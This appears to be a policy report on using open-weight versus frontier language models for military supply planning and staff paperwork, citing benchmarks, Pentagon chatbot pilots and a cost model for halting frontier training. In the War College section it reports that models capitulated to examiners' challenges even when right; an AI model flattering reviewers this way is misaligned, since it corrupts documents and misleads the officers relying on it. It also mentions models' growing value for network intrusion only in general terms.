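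*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) introduced OptiGuide, which its developers deployed for planning servers in Microsoft Azure's supply chain. When a planner asks a what-if question, the language model changes the solver's input, reruns it and explains the result in English. A logistics officer could ask what happens if the road from South to Unit C closes. In the example, North would have to supply Unit C, South would supply all of Unit B, and fuel use would rise from 380 to 410 liters.

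### An optimal answer to the wrong problem

A solver finds the best plan for the problem it receives, but it cannot check whether that problem matches the order. The table shows what happens if a language model misreads one sentence in the transport example.

| How the model writes the problem | Fuel in the "optimal" plan | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 380 liters | The plan follows the order |
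| Leaves out North's reserve | 350 liters | The plan empties North |
| Forbids the route from South to C | 410 liters | The plan works but wastes 30 liters |
| Applies the reserve to both depots | No solution | Staff notice that something is wrong |
| Treats the units' needs as upper limits | 0 liters | The plan sends nothing, and staff notice |

Leaving out the reserve is the most dangerous of these errors because an officer would probably prefer the resulting plan to the correct one. The flawed plan gives every unit what it asked for and uses less fuel, and the solver reports that it is optimal.

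*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of silent error in the table. If the model leaves out a constraint, the solver can return a plan that breaks the real rules. If the model adds one that doesn't exist, the solver may return a plan that is allowed but worse than necessary.

*OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b handled a problem about moving medicine between regions with different stocks and needs. The model allowed shipments only from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage, on the reasoning that any other shipment would only add cost. But a route through a third region can be cheaper. If the direct trip costs 10 and each half of the detour costs 3, the detour saves 4. The solver therefore found the cheapest plan without detours, although a plan with detours would have cost less.

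Planners can look for missing constraints by changing a number in the order. If the reserve in the transport example rises from 20 to 30 tons, the correct plan's fuel use rises from 380 to 400 liters. If the program still returns 350 liters, it omits the reserve constraint. The test works only for limits that affect the plan. South sends 40 of its 50 tons, so lowering its limit to 45 would not change the plan even if the program were correct.

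### How accurately models write the problem

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It tested 11 models on 561 expert-reviewed planning problems. About a fifth of the problems concerned routing and network flow, and almost a third concerned allocating resources and production. Each model received a description of the problem and its data format, then wrote a program for the solver Gurobi. An answer was correct if Gurobi reported an optimal solution with the same total cost or benefit as the reference solution. The table shows the seven most accurate models.

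| Model | Weights | Correct programs | Share of 561 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 512 | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 447 | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 442 | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | Open | 441 | 78.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 433 | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Open | 394 | 70.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 390 | 69.5% |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved six fewer problems than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved 71 fewer than Gemini, a gap far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude trailed Gemini by almost as much, so the large lead is specific to Gemini rather than common to closed models. The test did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap between open and closed models at the end of 2026 could be larger or smaller.

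Model size did not reliably predict accuracy. Qwen 3.6 27B was more accurate than an older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, its weights need 13.5 GB of memory, so a brigade headquarters could run it on one good workstation.

The 11 models wrote 6,171 programs, of which 1,907 failed. Most of these failures (1,569) were easy to notice because the solver never reported an optimal solution. For the other 338, the solver reported one, but the program was still wrong. These errors made up about one in 14 of all "optimal" results and could send trucks to the wrong place.

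Each model's correct programs also took 1.5 to 2 times as much total solver time as versions written by experts, though less than conventional versions. This matters little for a daily supply plan, because the typical program finished in under 40 seconds.

#### What feedback and hints add

A model does better if it can see its program's output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let models revise their programs over five turns after reading the solver's output, and gave them short hints about common mistakes, such as swapping the signs for goods that enter and leave a depot. They then trained gpt-oss-20b further on corrected problems and called the result OptiMind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems.

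| Model | Procedure | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One turn, no hints | 82.7 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | One turn, no hints | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | Five turns with hints | 85.2 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Five turns with hints | 75.1 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| OptiMind | Five turns with hints | 78.5 | 92.3 | 91.0 |

Feedback and hints reduced GPT-5's lead over the unadapted gpt-oss-20b from 23 points to 4 on Mamo-Complex and from 15 to 3 on OptMATH. Further training removed most of the remaining gap. But on IndustryOR, which contains realistic industrial problems, OptiMind still trailed GPT-5 by almost 7 points. The project's claim of frontier performance relies on a comparison in which OptiMind got the hints and GPT-5 did not. The hints also came partly from gpt-oss-20b's mistakes, so they suit that model best.

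In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that revision after running the code helped all 11 open Qwen models they tested, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, by up to 49 points. The revision step required no more training, so a military could add the same loop to any open model on its own servers. The solver also works offline, and units without a Gurobi license could use a free one.

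#### Harder problems and faulty tests

Older scores make all the models look worse than they are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had specialists review the three sets of problems and found that between 41 and 51 percent of the items needed correction or clarification. Some lacked data, and others had a wrong reference answer. After the corrections, gpt-oss-20b's scores rose from 40–60 percent to 70–90 percent with no change to the model.

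Real plans are also harder than most test problems because their constraints interact. A convoy plan may have to combine fuel, ammunition, truck capacity, crew rest and road closures, each of which can affect the others. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best published result on 190 retail problems with interacting constraints was only 31.1 percent. People had checked the reference solutions by hand, so faulty answers probably don't explain the low score.

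Planners also often have to calculate figures that their records don't contain. For example, they may have to work out a unit's fuel requirement from the number of vehicles, their consumption and the length of the operation. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tested models on problems where they had to derive such figures from data. The best average score on any type of task was 0.77 out of 1, and the smaller models produced no programs that ran.

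A stronger model can still leave out a constraint. *FrontierOR* (2026) classified the errors in programs for large planning problems and found that omitted capacity limits were typical. Wrongly specified constraints made up 39 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with 35 to 46 percent for three models including the open Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are shares of each model's errors, not totals, so Claude may still have made fewer errors.

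### Maps and long orders

Before a model can set up a transport problem, it has to find the depots, roads and limits in the order and on the map. Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues tested this kind of search in *Mil-SCORE* (2026). They worked with the US Army Research Laboratory to build the MilSCORE benchmark from one unclassified training scenario. Military experts wrote more than 100 questions about the scenario's orders, spreadsheets and 50 maps. Some questions test whether a model recognizes that a mission cannot succeed.

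The published results cover 60 questions in three groups of 20. Questions in the first group require one fact, those in the second require several facts from one source, and those in the third require combining sources. Each model could list files, read parts of an order, query spreadsheets and open maps, but it had to finish within ten steps.

| Model | One fact | One source | Several sources | Total |
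|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 12 | 15 | 35 (58.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 14 | 31 (51.7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 (26.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 (21.7%) |

The ranking mostly reflects the step limit. Palnitkar and colleagues explain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often used up their turns describing what they were going to do, while GPT-4o opened the files at once. A run that hit the limit counted as wrong. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer and generally stronger model, got none of the hardest questions right while GPT-4o got 15. Planners could allow more steps.

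Models often answered the easy questions from general knowledge without opening the documents, which is a more serious problem for supply planning. If a model does this for a bridge's weight limit, it may give a typical figure for such bridges, and the solver will then use that figure as the actual limit. The software should therefore require a source for every number that goes into the plan.

MilSCORE can't show whether open models are good enough. Its introduction lists Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2-VL 7B among the models studied, but its results table contains only closed models, and all four are well behind the current frontier.

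### Which tactical failures apply to supply

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Each model played a commander and proposed a course of action. Three of the nine models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then graded the proposals against checklists written by military law experts. These three may have favored answers like their own.

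| Group | Decision quality, 0 to 1 | Compliance with the laws of war |
|---|---|---|
| Three closed models | 0.77–0.84 | 85–92% |
| Three large open models | 0.65–0.71 | 76–82% |
| Three small open models, 16 bits | 0.17–0.22 | 31–39% |
| The same small models, 4 bits | 0.10–0.15 | 8–15% |

Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the small models, had the legal violation rate of almost 70 percent cited in the paper's summary. The large open models violated the rules in 18 to 24 percent of cases, and the closed models did so in 8 to 15 percent.

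These violations have little to do with supply planning, since planning a fuel delivery, for example, doesn't involve choosing targets. Two-thirds of them involved disproportionate force or attacks on protected sites, and most of the rest involved restricted weapons or indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Logistics has its own rules, such as those on moving ammunition and medical supplies, but WARBENCH did not test them.

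The quality scores also mainly measure tactics. The grading scheme gives three of its ten points for choosing targets, two for timing and two for protecting one's own troops. The remaining three are for "resource allocation", which here means assigning enough forces to a mission. The test's five-second limit doesn't matter for logistics, since a supply officer can wait the 17 to 31 seconds that the small models took.

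The damage from quantization (storing parameters with fewer bits) could carry over, but only for very small models. Li, Wang and colleagues tested quantization on models with three to four billion parameters, and did not quantize the large ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its parameters already at about four bits, so low precision doesn't ruin every model. A unit that wants a small model on a laptop should test the compressed version it will use.

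The models' most important failure for supply is in handling missing and contradictory information. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the testers removed 40 percent of the sentences in a scenario, and to 0.52 when they removed 60 percent. Replacing 40 percent of the information with conflicting reports did more harm, lowering the score to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict, and they seldom asked for clarification.

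Stock records often conflict. One report may give a depot 80 tons of fuel while a later one gives it 50, and a model that silently picks the larger figure will plan deliveries the depot can't supply. The best closed model in the test also had this problem, so switching to a closed model would not fix it. Ordinary software can protect against such errors better here than in tactical decisions, because it can block the solver from running when a figure is missing or two reports disagree.

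Knowing the rules of war is a separate skill from applying them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a multiple-choice test of American rules on war and military ethics. The open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8 percent on it, and GPT-4o scored 95.4 percent. Even Llama 3 8B scored 88.7 percent, far above the compliance rates of the somewhat smaller models in WARBENCH.

### 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds

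The team at Xi'an Technological University says its DeepSeek-based system can handle 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds instead of 48 hours, but accounts differ on what the system does with them. *Military simulation major breakthrough* (GMT8 Press, 2025), which is based on the university's announcement, describes software that automatically generates scenarios for military simulations. Global Times also calls it a generator in the headline of its report, *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025).

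Reuters, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, wrote that the system could "assess" the scenarios. The Decoder, a technology site, changed the verb to "analyze" in its summary of that article and left out Reuters' note that it could not verify the claim. Assessing a scenario means judging what would probably happen or what a commander should do, which is much harder than generating one by choosing the terrain, forces and events.

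At 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, the system would produce about 208 a second. If the language model wrote each one in full, even at only 100 tokens each, it would have to write almost 21,000 tokens a second, about 134 times the speed that FitzGerald and colleagues measured for GPT-5. More likely, the model sets up a few templates and ordinary software varies the details.

The comparison with human planners is also unclear. If a team needed 48 hours for all 10,000 scenarios, it would spend about 17 seconds on each, which is too little time for real planning. GMT8 Press' wording suggests that a commander needs 48 hours to arrange one scenario and the system then produces 10,000 possibilities. In that case, the claim compares one carefully prepared scenario with thousands of automatic variations, and the figure of 3,600 times faster means very little.

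Such speed is not evidence of quality. In the transport example, a computer could solve the problem 10,000 times with slightly different needs in a few seconds, but if the program left out the reserve, all 10,000 plans would be wrong. To show quality, experienced planners would have to review a sample of the scenarios without knowing which ones a machine had made, or a trial would have to show that staff made better plans with the system than without it. GMT8 Press mentions neither a review nor a trial, and its account does not mention supply.

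COA-GPT, from researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, has the same limits as evidence about logistics. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, it uses OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo to draft courses of action quickly. Both systems involve a language model, but they plan combat rather than deliveries.

### Recurring plans and new ones

Much supply planning repeats the same problem with new numbers. A division may have the same depots and roads for weeks while stocks and needs change every day. A specialist can write the mathematical problem once, test it and lock it. In the transport example, the specialist would define North's limit as its stock minus the reserve, so a language model could no longer leave the reserve out.

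The model would only have to extract the day's figures from messages and answer what-if questions. An open model is probably good enough for that if a clerk checks the figures, and a frontier model would save little time. Accurate figures matter more than the choice of model, because a plan based on a wrong depot stock report will fail however good the plan is otherwise.

A stronger model is more useful when the problem changes. If a port closes and supplies have to arrive by rail, for example, someone has to write new constraints under time pressure. At the rates Li, Huang and colleagues measured, DeepSeek-V4 Flash would fail on about 21 of 100 new problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about nine. If the same share of each model's failures were silent, about four of DeepSeek's plans and fewer than two of Gemini's would look optimal but be wrong. Gemini would save a specialist some repair work,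 but the specialist would still have to check every new formulation from either model before anyone used the plan.

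## Staff paperwork

Open-weight models can probably draft most of the documents a headquarters writes, but most of the evidence is about how widely they are used, not how good the drafts are. The US Army has run a chatbot on open models since 2024, and it had 75,000 users by August 2025. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for closed models, has since attracted far more users. Officials say it saves a great deal of time, but they support this with anecdotes. Drafting is also only one step in producing an official document. A model does little to speed up collecting the facts, getting other offices to agree or getting a signature, which limits how much a better model could help.

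### From draft to signature

A military headquarters writes orders, briefings, personnel evaluations, award citations, contract documents, and reports and replies to the legislature. Most of these follow a fixed layout and repeat much of an earlier version, so a language model given the facts can usually produce a passable draft.

Suppose an office has to spend 200 hours of staff time each year on a report to Congress about the condition of a vehicle fleet. An officer asks six other offices for figures and writes a draft based on last year's report. A clerk puts the draft into the prescribed format. The six offices, the budget staff and the lawyers then review it and ask for changes, and a senior official signs it. The hours in the table are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

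| Step | Hours without a model | Hours with a model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting figures | 50 | 50 | Other offices have to find and send them |
| Drafting | 70 | 10 | The model writes and the officer corrects |
| Formatting | 10 | 5 | The model fills in a template and a clerk repairs it |
| Review | 60 | 60 | Each office has to read the report and agree to it |
| Signature | 10 | 10 | The official wants a briefing before signing |
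| Total | 200 | 135 | |

The model saves 65 hours, about a third of the total. A better model that halved the remaining 15 hours of drafting and formatting would save only 7.5 more. A bad draft can add work later. If a reviewer finds an invented figure, for example, the officer has to correct it and send the report around again.

GenAI.mil was weak at formatting even when it ran a strong closed model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the portal with that model in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. The portal often failed when asked to format tables or change fonts, and it could not produce spreadsheet files, so users had to copy out the text and build the spreadsheet themselves. It also had no access to email or to SharePoint, where offices keep shared documents, so it could not fetch the figures for a report or send the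 draft to reviewers.

These are faults in the software around the model. A headquarters with an open model and good templates might format its documents more reliably than one with a frontier model and no templates.

Privacy rules also limit the use of models for personnel documents, however capable the model, because these documents concern named individuals. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) barred users of the service's own chatbot from entering personally identifiable information or anything the Privacy Act protects. A supervisor could ask for help with the wording of an award but had to leave out details that identified the recipient.

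According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, awards and evaluations are often late, and many leaders copy achievements from one document into another. An open model could easily write something better than a copied paragraph, as long as the supervisor tells it what the soldier did.

### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

Officials have given figures for the portal's use that are hard to reconcile. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In early July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On September 22, another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according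 to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Two days later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

If 2 million people used the portal in one week, more than 1.7 million must have used it at some point, so Mazol may have been repeating the July figure. Mazol's estimate of daily users is only a third of Michael's number and dates from three months later, which suggests that Michael's "every day" was an exaggeration.

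The growth figures are inflated as well. Michael compared the 1.5 million users with 80,000 in December 2025, an increase that gave Rogelberg (2026) its headline, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*. But the Air Force says that more than 700,000 people across the department had used its chatbot, NIPRGPT, by then. The 80,000 may count only users of commercial tools or only people who were active at the time. The 1.7 million is about 2.4 times the number of people who had ever tried NIPRGPT, and part of that increase is due to Hegseth's order that staff use AI.

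Michael said people use the portal, for example, to write job descriptions and draft reports to Congress. DefenseScoop shows an Army contracting officer at Fort Hood who uses it for contract support. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a special team that is streamlining procedures at the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Michael said the department does case studies of how people use the portal, but the published accounts don't break down its use by task.

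Staff had also built more than 100,000 "agents" by the spring. Schaeffer describes these as customizable chatbots, not software that carries out a job by itself. Schaeffer built one that wrote a news brief on personnel recovery every morning but could not email it.

Mazol said the Pentagon also plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, warned that computing capacity was short and that the department had to make sure its models were "fit for purpose" and the right size. Stanley did not mention open models, but anyone who wants to cut the cost of answering millions of routine requests has good reason to give the easy ones to a smaller model.

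### Whether it saves time

The best-known claim about time saved comes from Michael, who imagined a user asking the portal for "a congressional report that would otherwise take 200 hours" and getting it in five. Michael was paraphrasing enthusiastic users and did not name a report or describe a measurement. The imagined user first loads "all the papers", which somebody has already collected. In the vehicle example above, the time could drop from 200 hours to five only if the other offices stopped reviewing the report.

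Even if every report took 195 fewer hours, the total saving would be modest for a portal that serves about 3 million people. Rogelberg cites official data showing that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. At that number, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 150 people at 1,800 hours each.

The only claim about quality is weaker still, because it comes from a team judging its own work. According to Rogelberg, Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. The team came back about a week later and called it the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not say which report it was.

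GSA, the civilian agency that handles property and purchasing for the US government, has published somewhat better data. In the first five weeks, 3,959 employees, about 35 percent of its staff, used its chatbot, and half of them sent it six prompts or fewer. GenAI.mil's user count in the millions could likewise include many people who tried it only a few times. In a GSA staff survey, the benefit mentioned most often was saved time, but only 281 people responded, and frequent users were more likely to respond.

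GSA also found that 82 percent of its users never switched from the default model. They may not have known they could, or may not have cared, but most did not find the default bad enough to look for another.

### The earlier pilots

Before GenAI.mil, American troops had two large experimental chatbots. One of them, the Army's CamoGPT, gives the best evidence about open models in staff work because the Army named the models that CamoGPT used.

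| | CamoGPT | NIPRGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Opened | Spring 2024 | June 2024 |
| Models | Open models from Meta, Google and Mistral | Never disclosed, reportedly including Gemini and Claude |
| Networks | Unclassified and secret | Unclassified |
| Users | 10,000 (October 2024), 75,000 (August 2025) | 80,000 (first three months), over 700,000 (in total) |
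| What happened | Returned to research and development | Shut down at the end of 2025 |

#### CamoGPT

CamoGPT's team used existing models instead of training its own. Aidan Doyle, one of its engineers, said they "simply host published, open-source models" (Comanse, 2025, in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*). In early 2025 the system ran Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released in December 2024, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. About 4,000 people used it each day to write training materials, translate texts and search documents. The Army's training command also used it to look for references to diversity policies that the Trump administration wanted removed. The standard to beat was low, since Doyle described the competition as the search function in Adobe Acrobat.

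Eric Schmitz, one of the team's leaders, told WIRED that the model was "expendable" if a better one appeared and that the important thing was to build software soldiers would use. Doyle told Comanse that a model trained for the Army would be much better at recognizing Army acronyms. For ordinary memoranda, an office could probably fix most of the missed acronyms by giving the model a list of them.

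People kept returning to CamoGPT when they had few approved alternatives, so its popularity is only weak evidence of quality. Still, thousands of people evidently found Llama 3.3 worth using for this kind of work, and it is far weaker than the open models of late 2026. The U.S. Marine Corps' *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* authorized CamoGPT for Marines but warned that its output could be "entirely incorrect" and made users responsible for sufficient human review.

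CamoGPT kept running after GenAI.mil opened. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that CamoGPT became a research tool again after the Army introduced another service with more than 23 industry models. An Army spokesperson said CamoGPT had become popular because the Army had no general AI platform at the time. The Army did not say the open models had performed badly.

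#### NIPRGPT

NIPRGPT had almost ten times as many users, but its popularity can't count as evidence for open models. At launch, the laboratory was experimenting with open models on its own servers. However, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, the Air Force never disclosed which models the chatbot used, and they reportedly included Gemini and Claude, which are closed.

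DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* lists the chatbot's three main uses as summarizing documents, drafting documents and helping with code. In TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*, Collen Roller, who created the system, said that people used it to outline presentations and combine notes from several meetings. Roller's team had expected some users to ask how to make something destructive, but found that they were "just trying to get time back."

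A Space Force account in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes an office that used NIPRGPT to write entries for its task-tracking software, as well as code that automated jobs that had taken two or three people. Staff had to correct the code by hand. The office also defined a workflow, with spreadsheet templates and instructions for each group involved, in a field where many processes had no standard form. Some of the time saved may have come from agreeing on a procedure, which the office could have done without a language model.

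The Air Force planned from the start to replace NIPRGPT. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it an "experimental bridge" to commercial tools, and five months later the laboratory's AI lead said she hoped those tools would "vastly surpass" it. NIPRGPT was also short of computing power. The Army blocked it in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was building something it could buy.

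NIPRGPT closed when its contract ran out, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had to move their work to the new portal without an export tool, and that the Air Force admitted GenAI.mil might not meet every need. Mazol later dismissed the older systems as "homebrew, bespoke models." The Pentagon clearly expected commercial models to be better, and they probably were. But the record contains no comparison of the old and new systems on the same documents, so it doesn't show how much the change improved paperwork.

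#### A summary that nobody needed

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, suddenly had many more meetings to attend and summarize for offices as senior as the National Security Council. They tried using speech recognition and a language model to write the summaries. Schuyler Moore, then the command's technology chief, said at an Nvidia conference that this did not help because the recipients disagreed about what was important. That disagreement was unrelated to the model's strength.

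Champion (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel, is more optimistic about the same task in *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*. Champion imagines a staff officer who gives a model a meeting transcript at 6 p.m. The model produces a summary, a list of assigned tasks and a formatted slide, and the officer spot-checks them and leaves at 6:15. That officer writes for one commander and knows what the commander wants, whereas Central Command's staff wrote for many readers and someone had to decide what each of them needed.

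Central Command had more success with other uses after it put a language model on its secret network in early 2024. The model helped programmers write code, staff decide which documents they could disclose, and readers find the relevant part of a long document. Moore explained that coding worked well because errors in code are easy to catch. Errors in a short memorandum are also easy to catch if the officer who signs it knows the facts.

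### The War College examination

The US Army War College gave AI models a harder test than any of these: the oral examination that its students, who are senior officers, take at the end of their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how three faculty panels examined four closed models in February and March 2026. The project, MilBench, is unrelated to the Army test suite of the same name that researchers built for TRACLM.

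Each model answered two or three of the official questions aloud, and the examiners then challenged the answers with their own questions. They graded use of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The models received no course materials. On the college's scale, 4.33 is an A+ and 3.00 is a B, the lowest passing grade.

| Model | Average grade | Range | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
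| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

All four passed overall, although ChatGPT received at least one B−, and a student needs a B or better in every category.

The follow-up questions revealed the largest differences between the models. The first panel gave both ChatGPT and Gemini an A−, but Gemini's answers got worse from the second question on. One examiner said it would have earned high grades on its first answer alone. ChatGPT gave answers of about 30 seconds, kept returning to deterrence theory, and described an outdated procurement process as current. Claude usually began by explaining its approach to the question, and it gave one panel answers of nine or ten minutes. A fixed test that scored only the first answer would have missed many of these differences.

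Boyce and colleagues therefore argue that general benchmarks miss differences that matter to a military. If they are right, such benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. An open model could match a closed one on single questions and still do worse in a long discussion. The examination didn't test whether that happens, because it included only models with a reliable voice mode, none of them open.

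The ranking is also uncertain. All eight examiners knew they were grading machines, and they disagreed about how the models compared with students. One gave grades in the A range but predicted below-average or failing results in a later survey. Boyce and colleagues calculate that Claude's lead has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being luck, but their test treats the grades as independent even though the same few people gave all of them. A more cautious test would count panels instead of grades. If the four models were equally good, one of them would still come first with all three panels about 6 percent of the time.

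The test also graded speech, where models had problems that would not affect a written memorandum. Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, and noise or interruptions made models abandon their answers. Long answers impressed most of the examiners, but they would not suit a commander who asks for a one-page summary.

All four models tended to give in when an examiner challenged them, a weakness that matters for paperwork. Claude, the best of the four, replied to one objection with "Of course. You're right." An official document goes through several rounds of comments, some of them wrong. If an officer pastes them all into a model and asks for a new draft, the model may replace a correct figure with one that a senior reviewer misremembered. The officer has to decide which comments to accept, whichever model does the rewriting.

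The college has published its questions for examiners, its grading forms and its procedure, so another military school could repeat the examination with an open model and typed answers. Most outside researchers cannot repeat JointStaffBench, because access to it is restricted.

### More paper or better decisions

Even if models speed up writing, that may not help the commander who has to read the results. Suppose a staff section writes ten decision papers a week and its commander spends 20 minutes on each, or a little over three hours in total. If a model halves the time it takes to write a paper and the section responds by writing twenty, the commander must either find almost seven hours to read them or spend less time thinking about each decision.

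This objection is strongest for briefings, background papers and meeting summaries, since a headquarters can produce as many of those as it likes. It is weaker for evaluations, awards and required reports, because regulations and laws largely determine their number. The number of reports that Congress required from the Pentagon grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, before chatbots could have contributed. If reports take less work to write, officials might be less willing to resist new requirements, but there is no evidence of that yet.

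The main benefit of using an open model to draft required documents may be that they arrive on time. A soldier whose evaluation is late can miss a promotion board, and a plain but accurate draft would prevent that as well as an elegant one. But if a model makes every officer sound outstanding, the board can no longer tell them apart by the writing and has to rely on the facts in the file. Supervisors who copy old paragraphs have already caused some of this problem.

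A frontier model would not make the extra papers more useful, and it might encourage people to write more of them. A commander could do more by limiting the number and length of papers and asking staff to spend the time they save checking the facts.

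## The military cost of giving up frontier training

A military would lose little in translation, document sorting, summaries, logistics and paperwork if its country gave up frontier training while others kept publishing better open-weight models. It would lose more if every country stopped, but its rivals would miss the same improvements. These conclusions don't apply to work such as hacking, where each new generation of models still adds a lot. The nearest thing to a real test came in 2026, when the Pentagon removed Claude from its classified networks. Some work suffered at first, but the main replacements were other American frontier models, so the case is better evidence about the effects of switching models than about the effects of using an older one.

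### The loss as a sum over tasks

Public models already do much of this routine work about as well as the work requires. A state that stops frontier training keeps those models, because nobody can recall files that people have copied. For these tasks, the state therefore gives up only the improvements that later models would have brought.

That improvement differs from task to task, so the total loss is a sum:

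loss = *w*₁(*F*₁ − *P*₁) + *w*₂(*F*₂ − *P*₂) + …

The subscripts number the tasks. The weight *w* is the task's share of everything the state wants from military AI. *F* is the value of the best frontier model at some future date, and *P* is the value of the best public model the state can get at that date. If the state has a closed model that is better than the public ones, its value replaces *P*.

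Value here means usefulness after the normal checks, not a benchmark score.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Value is scored from 0 to 100, and public models trail the frontier by one year, which is longer than most estimates of the real lag.

| Task | Best public model today | In one year | In two years | In three years | Frontier model in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
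| Drafting translations | 90 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 97.5 |
| Breaking into networks | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

The value of translation levels off, because each year adds half as much as the year before. The value of network attacks rises by 15 points every year. The next table shows the state's loss after three years if it gives translation a weight of 0.8 and network attacks a weight of 0.2.

| Task | One state stops alone | All states stop |
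|---|---|---|
| Drafting translations | 0.8 × (97.5 − 97) = 0.4 | 0.8 × (97.5 − 90) = 6 |
| Breaking into networks | 0.2 × (90 − 75) = 3 | 0.2 × (90 − 30) = 12 |
| Total | 3.4 | 18 |

Network attacks have a fifth of the weight but account for most of the loss in both cases. A state that reversed the weights would lose 12.1 points by stopping alone and 49.5 if everyone stopped. The size of the loss therefore depends mainly on how much weight a state gives to tasks whose value keeps rising, and most of the five kinds of staff work are not among them.

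### If one state stops alone

A state that gives up frontier training alone can still download the models other countries publish. In the example, its disadvantage in translation shrinks from 4 points today to half a point in three years, because public and frontier models approach the same ceiling. Its disadvantage in network attacks stays at 15 points.

If American laboratories stopped frontier training and Chinese ones did not, the Pentagon would keep the closed models it already had. On Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model trails the closed frontier by 93 days, so at that pace a Chinese open-weight model would match the last American one after about three months. From then on, the best model the Pentagon could run would probably be Chinese.

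Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points out that classified and disconnected networks need models that run on their own hardware, and that the best downloadable ones increasingly come from China. Relying on Chinese models would be awkward, since the federal government already restricts DeepSeek and the House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. Ondrejka wants Washington to fund American open models as a defense asset, but is a senior executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in parts of the argument.

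Chinese developers reportedly train partly on the outputs of American models, so their progress could slow if American laboratories stopped producing better ones. China's most advanced models would then improve more slowly too, which would reduce the military disadvantage to the United States of giving up frontier training.

A more serious risk is that the remaining developers stop publishing. Releasing weights is a business decision, and a government can forbid it. A state that had stopped training would then be left with today's public models while its rival kept improving its own in private. In the example, the loss after three years would be 18 points instead of 3.4, and the rival would have that full advantage. A state considering stopping alone therefore has to estimate both how far public models trail and how likely others are to keep publishing.

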